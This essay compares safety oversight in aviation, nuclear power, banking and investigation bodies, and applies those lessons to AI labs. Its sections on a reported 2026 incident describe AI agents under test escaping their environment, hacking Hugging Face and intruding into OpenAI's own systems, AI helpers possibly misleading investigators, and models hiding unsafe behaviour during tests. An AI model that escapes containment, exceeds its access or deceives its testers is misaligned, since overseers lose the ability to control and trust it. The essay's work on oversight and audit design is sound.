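On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX triggered the aircraft's MCAS software shortly after take-off from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. That December the FAA estimated that without a fix the worldwide fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every two or three years. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian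 Airlines MAX crashed after the same kind of malfunction, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so.

The FAA might have approved MCAS even without delegation, since its engineers could have shared Boeing's assumptions about pilots. But delegation made it harder for them to discover that those assumptions were wrong. An outsider who sees only the documents a company chooses to send mostly checks whether those documents agree with one another.

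#### What has changed

The MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors and acts only once per event, and pilots train in a simulator for a malfunction. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individuals who act on its behalf, and makes it illegal for their managers to interfere. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates decisions on critical new design features.

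These reforms did not prevent the panel blowout of January 2024, which came from poor work in the factory. The FAA then limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build, and an expert panel reported the same year that Boeing staff still had reason to fear retaliation. In 2025 the FAA relaxed its oversight. It renewed Boeing's authority to act on its behalf until 2028, raised the production limit from 38 aircraft a month to 42, and let Boeing alternate weeks with FAA inspectors in issuing final safety certificates for some aircraft. Alternating lets the FAA compare Boeing's inspections with its own.

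No senior executive went to prison. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to avoid prosecution for deceiving the FAA. Prosecutors said in 2024 that the company had broken the agreement, but they later asked to drop the case, and a judge reluctantly dismissed it in November 2025.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and cut the power to its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The plant's operator, TEPCO, had prepared it for waves of 5.7 metres. TEPCO's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, but managers asked for more study instead of building defences. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre estimate four days before the disaster.

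Before the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between promoting and regulating it. In 2012 a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. It found that in 1993 another government safety body had asked the power companies to write the justification for not requiring them to prepare for a long loss of power.

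The regulator's weakness does not fully explain the accident. The Onagawa plant, which another company ran under the same regulator, was closer to the earthquake and faced a wave of similar height. It shut down safely, largely because its builders had put it nearly 15 metres above the sea. Japanese courts also acquitted TEPCO's former executives of negligence, finding that they could not have foreseen such a wave with enough certainty. Under a poor regulator, the public's safety depends on the company being careful.

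Japan set up a new regulator in 2012, outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power. In November 2024 the regulator refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, at the Tsuruga plant, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. Anyone judging a regulator's independence should ask when it last refused something a company badly wanted.

### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

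American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a US power reactor belongs to it. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends about two weeks at each plant, watches people work and grades the plant from 1 to 5. INPO announces the grades at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives, so a chief executive whose plant gets a poor grade has to face the others.

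Companies face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Under federal law, if an accident at any plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers, every company may have to pay up to about $160 million for each of its reactors. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

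Rees describes how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. After the shutdown, INPO's president sent a scathing letter to the operating company's directors, and the company's chairman and president left within months. Peer pressure was therefore strongest after the regulator had acted.

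Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules in those years, and companies earned more when their reactors ran without interruption. INPO's visits didn't stop acid from eating through the reactor lid at Davis-Besse. INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential, which encourages frankness but prevents the public from checking them.

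An industry body that can't penalise its members can be worse than having none. After the Bhopal disaster, the American chemical industry started Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that at first had no outside inspections and no real threat of expulsion. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable non-members. The programme may have attracted companies that wanted a better reputation without paying for real improvements.

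### An investigator that cannot punish

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. It does not write safety rules or fine anyone who breaks them, so it has no past approvals to defend. Congress separated it from the transportation department in 1975 for this reason. The president appoints its five members, and no more than three can be from the same party.

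The NTSB needs help from the companies it investigates, because they know their own equipment best. It lets manufacturers, airlines and unions send technical experts to help gather facts, but excludes lawyers and insurers. Only the board decides the probable cause. It publishes its evidence along with its report. Litigants may not use the board's conclusions in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it less risky for companies to be frank.

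The inquiry into the 2024 Boeing blowout tested these rules. In March that year the NTSB's chair told senators that Boeing had not provided the names of workers who might have handled the panel, and Boeing supplied a list the same day. In June a Boeing executive discussed the investigation with journalists without permission. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation and barred the company from questioning witnesses at a hearing. In 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training and supervision, and the FAA for ineffective oversight.

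Recipients have adopted more than four in five of the NTSB's recommendations, although they are not required to. Commercial flying in the United States also became far safer over the same decades, but better engines, radar and training contributed too. The board usually investigates after people have died. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then examined data that the FAA could have checked beforehand and found 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners there in a little over three years.

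### Approving the people in charge

Some authorities check who runs a company as well as how it is run. European aviation law requires an airline to name an "accountable manager", who must be able to fund whatever safety requires, and managers for areas such as flight operations and training. The aviation authority must accept them all. The NRC licenses the individuals who operate a reactor's controls, but not the executives who set their budget.

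British banking has the most developed version of these checks. Since 2016 banks have needed regulators' approval to fill certain senior posts. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can fine or ban a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. Barclays kept Jes Staley as chief executive for three more years after regulators fined him about £642,000 in 2018 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that criticised one of his appointments.

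In a 2020 review by one of the regulators, about 95 per cent of firms surveyed said the rules had improved behaviour, but they were answering their own supervisor, which weakens this evidence. Regulators formally reject few candidates, partly because banks withdraw those who seem likely to fail. Approval takes time, and in 2025 the British government proposed exempting some posts. A regulator may also favour conventional candidates, or misjudge who is suitable in the same ways the industry does.

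No such rule applies to AI labs. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 give no authority a veto over a lab's chief executive or head of safety. The EU code of practice describes who should be responsible for risk but lets the company choose them. In the most detailed auditing proposal, from January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommend that an official body accredit auditors, but they do not ask for approval of executives. A narrower rule could require approval only for the person with the power to stop a launch, and make the company explain to the regulator any decision to remove that person.

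### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI discovered this about a week late. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer whose data might be affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that an internal team had noticed agents reaching the open internet in late May. OpenAI acknowledged that it could have responded sooner to early signals.

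AI has no equivalent of the NTSB, so OpenAI wrote its own report and invited three outsiders, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, to write another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state the terms of their investigation unusually openly, which allows a comparison with the NTSB's.

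| | NTSB, after the Boeing blowout | METR and Redwood Research, at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the scope | NTSB | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed on seven questions |
| Access to evidence | Legal power to demand it | Whatever OpenAI agreed to provide |
| Time | About 17 months | Six days on site |
| Control of publication | NTSB, within laws on trade secrets | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the broad terms of the inquiry |
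| Could they judge the company's repairs? | Yes | No |

The inquiry had strengths. METR took no payment, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing. OpenAI shared about 1,300 unredacted records of what the agents had done and thought, although most seemed to have small gaps. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered questions. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report noted.

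But the limits shaped what they could find. OpenAI first invited them for two days, with about 285 records, and asked them back twice after they pointed out gaps. Cotra said that their view of the incident changed substantially over the six days, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. If the inquiry had ended on schedule, the public would have received a poorer account, and nobody outside OpenAI could have demanded a better one.

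To read so much material in time, they had to rely on AI agents running one of the models involved in the attack. They caught these agents making mistakes and could not rule out that some had deliberately misled them.

The agreed dates ended on 13 July, so the investigators could not examine how OpenAI's agents broke further into the company's own systems during the following week. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought this later activity was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was. The investigation also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. METR had called for much more the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. It wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent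 root-cause investigations*. The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had made inaccessible to its own researchers too.

The investigators also admitted that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Still, NTSB investigators don't face this pressure, because they don't need Boeing's permission to investigate an accident.

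Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee now at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that outsiders get access to the systems of nuclear and aircraft companies, which also have trade secrets to protect. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express, an OpenAI spokesperson said the collaboration set an important precedent and that the company would use what it had learned to support future inquiries.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

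On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. OpenAI announced the first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company also presented them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

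| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI approves in advance which staff it may freely talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
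| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms give assessors less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

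A list of approved staff can hide a problem even if everyone on it is honest. Suppose ten of 200 employees know about a serious fault, and assessors may speak to 20. If the assessors choose the 20 at random, they have about a 66 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the ten. If managers first exclude eight of the ten as known critics, the chance drops to about 20 per cent. OpenAI may not intend to exclude critics, but since the October dismissals its staff have had reason to be careful with outsiders.

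Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, argues in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the assessments as useful work by credible groups, but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessment of safety culture would have to check that first.

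Evaluators' control over publication has improved in one respect. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post about an OpenAI model it evaluated in June. In a trial that summer, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a summary, and could not reveal on their own authority what the company had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Under OpenAI's new terms with Apollo, the company may not ask Apollo to delete a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how deletions affect its conclusions. But Apollo cannot publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

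### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on the day it announced the assessments. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. Bonta blamed an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and that the lawsuit singled the company out for something every major lab had found.

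*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta had subpoenaed the company at the end of September. If the two figures count the same kind of event, the public had heard about no more than a third of the incidents. The lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

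The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, about the value of the free computing the outside investigators used. A court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum. The state also requests court orders forcing OpenAI to change how it tests models, which would probably matter more than the fines.

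Lawsuits can discourage the openness that investigators need. A company that expects to be sued has reason to limit what outsiders write down, and AI labs have no equivalent of the rule that keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of damages cases. Voluntary reporting also makes it hard to know how often incidents happen. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman quoted in The Indian Express, believed the incident was unprecedented but said he could not be sure because companies do not have to report such events. He has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.

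### Auditing AI labs

Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits in which outsiders with secure access to confidential information verify a lab's safety claims. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and uses models internally. Internal use matters because a model can do harm before its release, as happened in the Hugging Face attack six months after their proposal.

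One proposal defines four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them about a particular system. At the second, which the proposal recommends as a near-term goal for the leading labs, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. OpenAI's November assessments offer deep access in some areas, but they do not reach the second level because none covers the whole company.

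An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as safety culture, and review them again after a major release or a serious incident.

An audit's findings can depend on who pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and three other economists (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories and paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and the assigned auditors later earned more for accuracy. The assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and their factories then polluted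 less. Safety culture is much harder to measure than pollution, so an auditor of an AI lab could even more easily skew the findings to please the client.

Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between labs and auditors. They also recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that Congress created in 2002 after Arthur Andersen approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron. Several of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which could gain work from such a system but would also have to follow its rules.

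### Too few independent experts

Barkett and colleagues argue that people learn to evaluate the most advanced AI mainly by building it, so expertise is concentrated inside the labs. In 2026 one organisation, METR, evaluated an OpenAI model, investigated the Hugging Face attack, tested OpenAI's monitoring and agreed to assess a training run. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also compared risks at several companies, which approved what confidential information it could disclose. When a few organisations do so much of the work, a damaged relationship between one of them and a lab could remove much of the outside scrutiny.

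Outside checks would not require many people. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, which amounts to two years of one person's work. If each of five labs needed four assessments of that size a year, 40 full-time assessors could do them. By comparison, the FAA said it would need 10,000 more staff to certify aircraft without manufacturers' help.

But the labs want to hire the same 40 people and can pay them more. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned it down. Waiting periods would protect independence but shrink the supply of assessors, because many suitable people have recently worked at a lab. Labs also fear that assessors will take secrets to competitors.

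Barkett and colleagues want outside evaluators to be funded by someone other than the companies they evaluate, and to have access that does not depend on those companies' cooperation. With a compulsory levy on all the labs, paid into a common fund as in Gujarat, no lab would pay its own assessors directly. At $1 million a year each, 40 assessors would cost $40 million a year, less than 1 per cent of what OpenAI staff received for their shares in October 2025.

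## Which practices carry over to AI labs

Most safety practices that people recommend to AI labs come from aviation, nuclear power and the armed forces. Organisations in those fields often run the same equipment for decades, while an AI lab replaces its main product every few months. A lab should therefore find out what made a practice work elsewhere before copying it. Researchers have disagreed since the 1980s about what makes these practices work, and some doubt that good practices can prevent every disaster.

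### Perrow's normal accidents

Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where more than half of the reactor core melted. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* attributes the meltdown to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading instrument readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

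Perrow calls a system complex if its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways, and tightly coupled if failures spread before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can cover for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so people understand why it is failing even if they can't stop it. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so sooner or later small failures will combine and defeat its safeguards, however hard everyone tries to prevent it. Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because it is built into the system, though it may be very rare.

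Complexity and tight coupling also require opposite styles of management. Failures spread quickly in a tightly coupled system, so someone at the top has to give immediate orders. In a complex system, failures can combine unexpectedly, and only the people closest to the equipment may understand what is happening, so they need freedom to act. Perrow doubted that an organisation could centralise control and also give operators that freedom. He wanted society to abandon the systems with the greatest potential for catastrophe, shrink them, or redesign them so that failures could not spread.

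But Perrow did not think most famous disasters were normal accidents. He blamed Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl on large, avoidable mistakes, and *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) added Fukushima and BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. So even on his account, better management could have prevented many of the worst accidents on record.

### Organisations that rarely fail

In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Karlene Roberts and Todd La Porte, began studying organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's pessimism. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres did dangerous, complicated work under time pressure with very few accidents. Because the first error might be "the last trial", as *Organizing for Reliability* puts it, they could not rely on trial and error.

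Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and a colleague later described five principles that such organisations follow, which Myers and Sutcliffe, in *High reliability organising in healthcare*, list:

- **Preoccupation with failure:** staff treat small faults as possible signs of larger ones.
- **Reluctance to simplify:** they distrust the first easy explanation.
- **Sensitivity to operations:** leaders know what is happening where the work is done.
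- **Commitment to resilience:** people practise recovering from errors that they failed to prevent.
- **Deference to expertise:** in an emergency, the person who knows most decides, whatever their rank.

Even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing. If high-reliability researchers are right, an organisation can learn to avoid the accidents that Perrow considered inevitable.

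### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using formerly secret records of the US nuclear arsenal. According to Robertson's review of *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan's cases included the Cuban missile crisis, the early-warning system and a bomber crash at Thule in Greenland.

On 25 October 1962, during the missile crisis, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a bear climbing the fence and mistook it for a person. He shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for fighters armed with nuclear missiles to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis, so they thought war had begun. An officer drove towards the runway and signalled them to stop.

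In January 1968, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed near the base at Thule. The bomber was itself a safety measure, watching the base's early-warning radar so that commanders would have a second source of information if they lost contact with the base. None of the bombs produced a nuclear explosion, but if one had, commanders might have mistaken it for the start of a Soviet attack.

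Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained such events better. *Limits of safety*, a summary of his research, gives three reasons: backup devices often share hidden weaknesses, failures spread quickly, and people protect their own part of the organisation instead of learning from accidents. In *The limits of safety*, Sagan also argued that backups, discipline and learning from experience had not made the arsenal safe.

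The same near misses could support the opposite conclusion, since the safeguards held every time. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that no nuclear weapon had gone off by accident in more than 60 years. But we can't tell from that record whether good management or luck prevented an accident, because even with a risk of 3 per cent a year, there would have been a 16 per cent chance of getting through 60 years without an accidental explosion.

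### Safety as a matter of control

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and her co-authors think both theories pay too little attention to design. Air traffic control is safe partly because engineers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. High reliability researchers also chose organisations with good safety records, so their studies do not show that the practices they saw caused those records.

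Leveson and colleagues add that reliable parts do not guarantee a safe system. The Mars Polar Lander crashed even though every part did what its specification required. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during descent, a sensor produced a brief signal, as engineers expected, but the software registered the signal as a landing and switched off the engines.

Their method treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the limits that would prevent them. For each limit, they ask who or what enforces it, how the enforcer would detect that the limit had failed, and how the enforcer's picture of the situation could become wrong. Shared values are one means of control, alongside rules, equipment and supervision.

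OpenAI could apply this to the attack on Hugging Face. One limit is that an AI agent under test must not access outside computers. An internal team saw agents cross that limit in May, so an analyst would ask who received the finding and whether that person could have halted the tests before the July attack. A survey of how much staff cared about safety would answer neither question.

Leveson and colleagues have used the method on projects from missile defence to outpatient surgery, which shows that it is practical, but not that it reduced accidents. In their simulation of NASA's plans to return to the Moon, attempts to speed up development made the design much less safe and shortened the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because hurried work had to be redone. Hurrying could save more time in software, which may be quicker to redo than a spacecraft. Kroll and colleagues leave open whether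 the method works for AI models, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following a written specification.

### Why little might carry over

La Porte and a colleague wrote that people in high reliability organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". This is not true of AI labs, where researchers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

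Labs also get less practice. If a mistake happens once in 500 attempts, a carrier crew that handles 100 landings a day will see it about once every five days, but a lab that launches five models a year will see it about once a century. And when a lab doubles in size within a year, at least half of its staff have less than a year's experience there.

Competition also affects whether a practice carries over. The aircraft carriers that the researchers watched were on peacetime exercises and could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme covers only flooding, which nobody on a submarine has any reason to risk, and the Navy has no commercial competitors. Leveson and colleagues therefore warn against expecting the same results elsewhere.

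Older industries can also rely on agreed standards. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* reports that in aviation, nuclear power, food and medicines, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable and outsiders check that companies comply. AI labs have mostly set their own limits, although California and the EU now impose some legal duties.

Aircraft designers aim to keep the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight-hour. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that such a target would be meaningless for AI, because AI lacks accident statistics and well-defined ways of failing, and the technology keeps changing. An AI model might also hide unsafe behaviour during a test, whereas inspecting a corroded pipe does not change its condition. Navaie does carry over the principle that a safety claim needs stronger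 evidence when the possible harm is worse and harder to undo.

#### What happened in hospitals

Hospitals have tried to import high reliability practices for about two decades. The main American hospital accreditor proposed that all hospitals adopt the five principles. Myers and Sutcliffe report that most attempts have been superficial and that little is known about how well they worked. Sutcliffe helped formulate the principles, so this assessment is unlikely to be biased against them.

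At a Canadian hospital, one programme had largely taken hold, especially among nurses. Staff noticed more attention to failures and daily operations, but much less change in who made decisions. Some rejected the principles as worded, and one said, "We definitely don't have a reluctance to simplify". Training had evidently taught staff new terms more easily than it had shifted authority. *Safety III* (2026) similarly describes progress against preventable harm in healthcare as limited outside a few areas.

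Hospitals know far more about their hazards than AI labs do, so their difficulties are discouraging for labs. But many hospitals tried to change how staff behave through courses while keeping the same hierarchy, and a lab could avoid that mistake.

#### Culture is necessary but not sufficient

David Manheim, a researcher who works on AI risk, argued in 2023 that other safety measures depend on culture, because people who don't care about safety turn audits and standards into box-ticking. But people still need these measures, and ways of analysing risk, to act on their concern for safety.

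Manheim also saw several obstacles to building such a culture in AI. People in the field disagree about what the dangers are. Unlike pilots, who share their passengers' danger, AI developers may build models that harm strangers years later. Developers also have few routines like the daily checklists that keep pilots mindful of safety. Manheim suggested that regular audits and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, could partly serve the same purpose.

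In an online discussion about high reliability organisations and AI companies, one participant predicted that labs would copy expensive practices that did not suit their work, and that staff would get used to ignoring them. These practices could then cause the normalisation of deviance that they were meant to prevent. The participant still wanted to keep some lessons from airlines, such as having enough crew for a sudden emergency and ensuring that junior officers dare to correct the captain.

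Another participant noted that an American hospital group had taken about eight years to reduce its rate of serious safety events, and concluded that labs should start at once if they expected to build dangerous systems sooner than that. The same person later questioned how much to rely on the hospital group's figures.

### Why much might carry over

Kroll and colleagues argue that the lessons of past disasters are about organisations, so they apply to any technology. A test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and customers withdrew their money until it collapsed. An AI lab could make the same mistake by loosening a test that its new model failed, and it can forbid this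 without understanding the model's inner workings.

They also point out that technology companies already restrain themselves when they run large websites. In a discipline called site reliability engineering, a company decides in advance how much failure it will accept. If a service has to work 99.9 per cent of the time, it may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, engineers can delay new features until the service is stable again. Executives can overrule them, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review.

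This is good evidence that a fast-moving software company can let engineers delay a launch. But websites are an easy case, because outages are frequent, simple to measure and expensive for the company. Catastrophes are rare and hard to measure, and most of the harm may fall on people outside the company. Kroll and colleagues accept that the system depends on leaders' commitment, and that regulation may be needed where safety conflicts with a company's interests.

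#### Their rejection of existential risk

Kroll and colleagues dismiss talk of human extinction and want AI safety to focus on harm from existing systems. One example is a healthcare algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were because it used past spending to measure need. A board therefore cannot cite them for the claim that aviation's practices would keep a highly capable AI under control.

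Most of the organisational lessons do not depend on believing that AI could cause human extinction. Managers who punish people for reporting bad news will miss warnings about both a biased algorithm and an escaping AI agent. People who disagree about extinction can adopt the same rules for reporting problems and stopping launches.

The disagreement matters more for practices that rely on tests. Kroll and colleagues regard surprising behaviour as an ordinary feature of complicated software and think better analysis can often anticipate it. If Navaie is right that models may hide what they would do, passing a test is weaker evidence for a model than for other software. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had the same worry about their AI helpers. A lab that takes this possibility seriously needs safeguards that still work if the model has fooled its testers.

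### Sorting the practices

A board can test whether a practice will carry over by imagining its use in the week before the launch of an unfamiliar model. The practice may depend on records of past failures, or on new models behaving like earlier ones. If it depends on neither, it needs only people who report honestly and someone with the authority to act.

| Practice | What it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
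| Authority to stop a launch | Honesty and authority | People can wait without knowing how the model would fail |
| Protection for staff who report dangers | Honesty and authority | Managers can refrain from retaliation whatever the technology |
| Evidence requirements set in advance | Honesty and authority | Staff can record that evidence is missing |
| Limits on what a model can reach | Honesty and authority | They contain failures that nobody foresaw |
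| Audits of whether a lab keeps its promises | Honesty and authority | Auditors compare records with commitments |
| Statistics from near-miss reports | History of incidents | One report can reveal a fault, but patterns need many |
| Bonuses tied to warning signs | History of incidents | Nobody yet knows which signs precede an AI catastrophe |
| Surveys or hiring tests used as predictors | History of incidents | Researchers must compare scores with later events |
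| Insurance priced by risk | History of incidents | Insurers need past losses to set a price |
| Detailed technical checklists | Settled technology | The right steps may change with each model |
| Licences for individual operators | Settled technology | Examiners must know what a competent operator would do |
| Certification to a numerical risk target | Settled technology | Testers need known ways of failing and a stable product |
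| Freedom to improvise in an emergency | Settled technology | Staff must be able to foresee what their actions will do |

A lab can safely give many people the authority to stop something only if stopping is itself safe. The sailor on the carrier can only abort a landing, which almost always makes things safer because the sky around the ship is nearly empty. At a busy airport, a pilot who aborts a landing may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from another runway. Postponing the release of a new model is like aborting a landing on the carrier, so a lab can safely let many people do it. The lab needs a backup plan before it switches off a model that hospitals already use, because stopping could then cause harm, as it could at the airport. Anthropic similarly argued, when it dropped its promise to pause, that pausing could make things less safe if careless competitors kept going.

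When nobody knows how a system will fail, the most useful practice for AI labs to adopt is limiting what a model can reach, which follows Perrow's advice to keep failures from spreading. A lab can test agents on computers with no outside connection, or release a model to a few users first. These limits slow down the work and cannot make the model itself any simpler.

Adding more monitors is less dependable. Suppose two AI monitors each miss 10 out of 100 dangerous actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one. If half of each monitor's misses come from a shared weakness, both will miss about five. Challenger's O-rings had this problem because the cold affected both the primary and backup rings.

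Labs should start collecting reports now, without waiting for a history of incidents. If California's complaint is right that OpenAI had more than 80 incidents, OpenAI already has a useful history, and labs could build a larger one by sharing their reports. Until labs have analysed enough reports, they should use bonuses and surveys cautiously.

AI labs can adopt parts of some practices while the technology is still changing. A lab can practise disconnecting the computers that run a model and measure how long that takes, even if it does not understand the model well enough to write a complete emergency checklist. It can also write a safety case without claiming that the risk is as low as one in a billion, as long as it says which dangers it has not been able to test.

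Honesty and authority are harder to carry over to AI labs than their place in the table might suggest. Kroll and colleagues repeat the warning that a company cannot install a culture like an operating system. They cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when the others knew the person was only playing a role. An official critic needs access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision. A lab can create the post quickly, but its staff will judge it by what happens the first time the critic opposes a launch that the chief executive wants.
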